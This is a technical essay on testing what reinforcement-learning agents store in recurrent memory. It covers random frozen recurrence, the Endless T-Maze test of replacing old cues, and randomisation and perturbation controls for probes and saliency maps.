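Decoding a fact from a trained network doesn't show that training taught the network to store it. In an October 2026 study, Wang, He and Jin tested how much recurrent units need to learn by freezing GRU and LRU units with random weights. They trained only the image encoder, the output layers and the *mixers*, which are small layers that follow each recurrent unit. For the LRU agent with PQN, this reduced the number of trained weights from 858,114 to 331,778.

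They tested the agents on the partially observable versions of BattleShip, CountRecall, MineSweeper and Navigator from POPGym Arcade, with 20 million training steps and five seeds. The last column gives results on 18 tasks from the original POPGym.

| Network | Four POPGym Arcade games | 18 POPGym tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LRU, fully trained | 0.624 | 0.458 |
| LRU, recurrence frozen | 0.694 | 0.464 |
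| GRU, fully trained | 0.676 | 0.435 |
| GRU, recurrence frozen | 0.643 | 0.386 |

Freezing the recurrence hurt performance when the delay was very long. On a task that requires remembering one bit, the trained LRU was perfect with delays of up to 512 steps and the frozen one with delays of up to 256. Both GRUs were perfect up to 128.

The rule that carries the state from one step to the next can therefore be random. But these results don't show that only the readout was learned. On the Arcade games, gradients passed through the frozen units to the image encoder, so training still shaped what went into the memory. The encoder could learn to put the treasure's position into components that happened to fade slowly.

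Another of their experiments comes closer to testing that. The original POPGym tasks have no image encoder, so observations go straight into the first recurrent unit. When the recurrence and the mixers were both frozen, so that only the output layers could learn, the LRU scored 0.392. Training the mixers raised this to 0.464, and raised the GRU's score from 0.341 to 0.386. The agents could therefore get much of their performance just by learning to read a random memory, but they did better when they also learned how to process the information on the way.

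A probe therefore needs the untrained network as a control. If the treasure's column is just as easy to decode from a random network, decoding it from the trained agent is no evidence that the agent learned to store it, though the agent may still use it. In the Arcade games, a third network with a trained encoder and frozen recurrence would help separate learning what to write to memory from learning how to keep it. Wang, He and Jin compared returns but did not probe the states, so this remains to be done.

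### Retaining a fact and replacing it

Navigator never requires an agent to discard the treasure's position, but in other tasks old facts become misleading. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built the Endless T-Maze to test whether agents can replace such facts. Each corridor begins with a new cue for the turn at its end, and this cue replaces the previous one. The agent only has to retain a cue if there is one corridor, but has to replace it at each new corridor if there are more.

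They compared an LSTM with three other designs. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade exponentially, Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) uses a learned matrix to strengthen or weaken parts of its state, and GTrXL is a gated transformer. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent made every turn correctly, for corridors of exactly ten steps and for corridors of random length up to ten steps.

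| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Fixed | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Fixed | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Random | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

FFM retained one cue perfectly but failed completely with three corridors of random length. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the memory is a single number that shrinks by a tenth at every step. Each cue adds 1 for right or −1 for left, and the agent turns according to the number's sign. If the corridors are ten steps long, the previous cue has faded to 0.35 of its original strength when a new one arrives, so the new cue outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If the corridors are only two steps long, the two previous cues still have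 strengths of 0.81 and 0.66, and together they can outweigh the new one. Faster fading would fix this but could lose the cue in a long corridor. FFM has many traces with different rates, so this is only a partial explanation.

An LSTM can instead learn to erase the old cue when a new one appears. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute its success to this learned forgetting, and recurrent networks with fewer gates generalised less well. On their harder task, in which the agent must keep track of several coloured cubes as some of them move, every design scored zero, including the LSTM.

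An agent with a low score may have kept the old cue in memory or retained no cue at all. An agent that guesses at three junctions gets all of them right 12.5 per cent of the time, close to GTrXL's results, so GTrXL may not have retained any cue. Probes for the current and previous cues would distinguish these failures. If only the previous cue is decodable, the memory failed to update. If both are, the agent may have trouble telling them apart, and editing the memory along each cue's direction would show which one controls the turn.

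### Test the attribution map as well

Attribution maps also need controls. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and redrawing the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. In image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharper pictures, gave similar maps even after the upper layers were randomized. A second test trains a network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

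Later work qualified these conclusions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the results reflected the chosen tasks rather than the methods. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so even a faithful map may keep some of its structure.

For a map over time, it is best to randomise the encoder, the memory and the output layers separately, with several random draws of each. The pattern within each frame and each frame's share of the gradient also need separate comparisons. If the treasure stays bright with a random encoder, the hotspot may only mark a region of high contrast. If the shares stay the same with a random memory, they are poor evidence of learning, as is a Temporal Range that an untrained network matches. Unchanged shares are quite likely for an LRU, given how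 well frozen memories work.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen showed how to test an explanation based on a saliency map. In Breakout, saliency around a tunnel through the bricks suggested that the agent was aiming for tunnels. When they moved the brick pattern sideways, the saliency did not reliably follow the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the on-screen score in several ways, and the agent's performance fell by different amounts while the maps stayed similar. Bush and colleagues cited this critique when they chose probes over attribution maps.

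To apply the Breakout test to memory, a researcher can move the treasure in the first frame of a recorded Navigator game, replay the same later frames and recompute the map. A hotspot that represents the treasure should move with it, and one that stays in place reflects that part of the screen. To adapt the shuffled-label test, a researcher can train a second agent on boards where the first frame shows the treasure in a random, incorrect place. That picture is useless for finding the treasure, so if it is as bright on the second agent's maps as on the first's, its brightness does not show that the first agent learned to use it.
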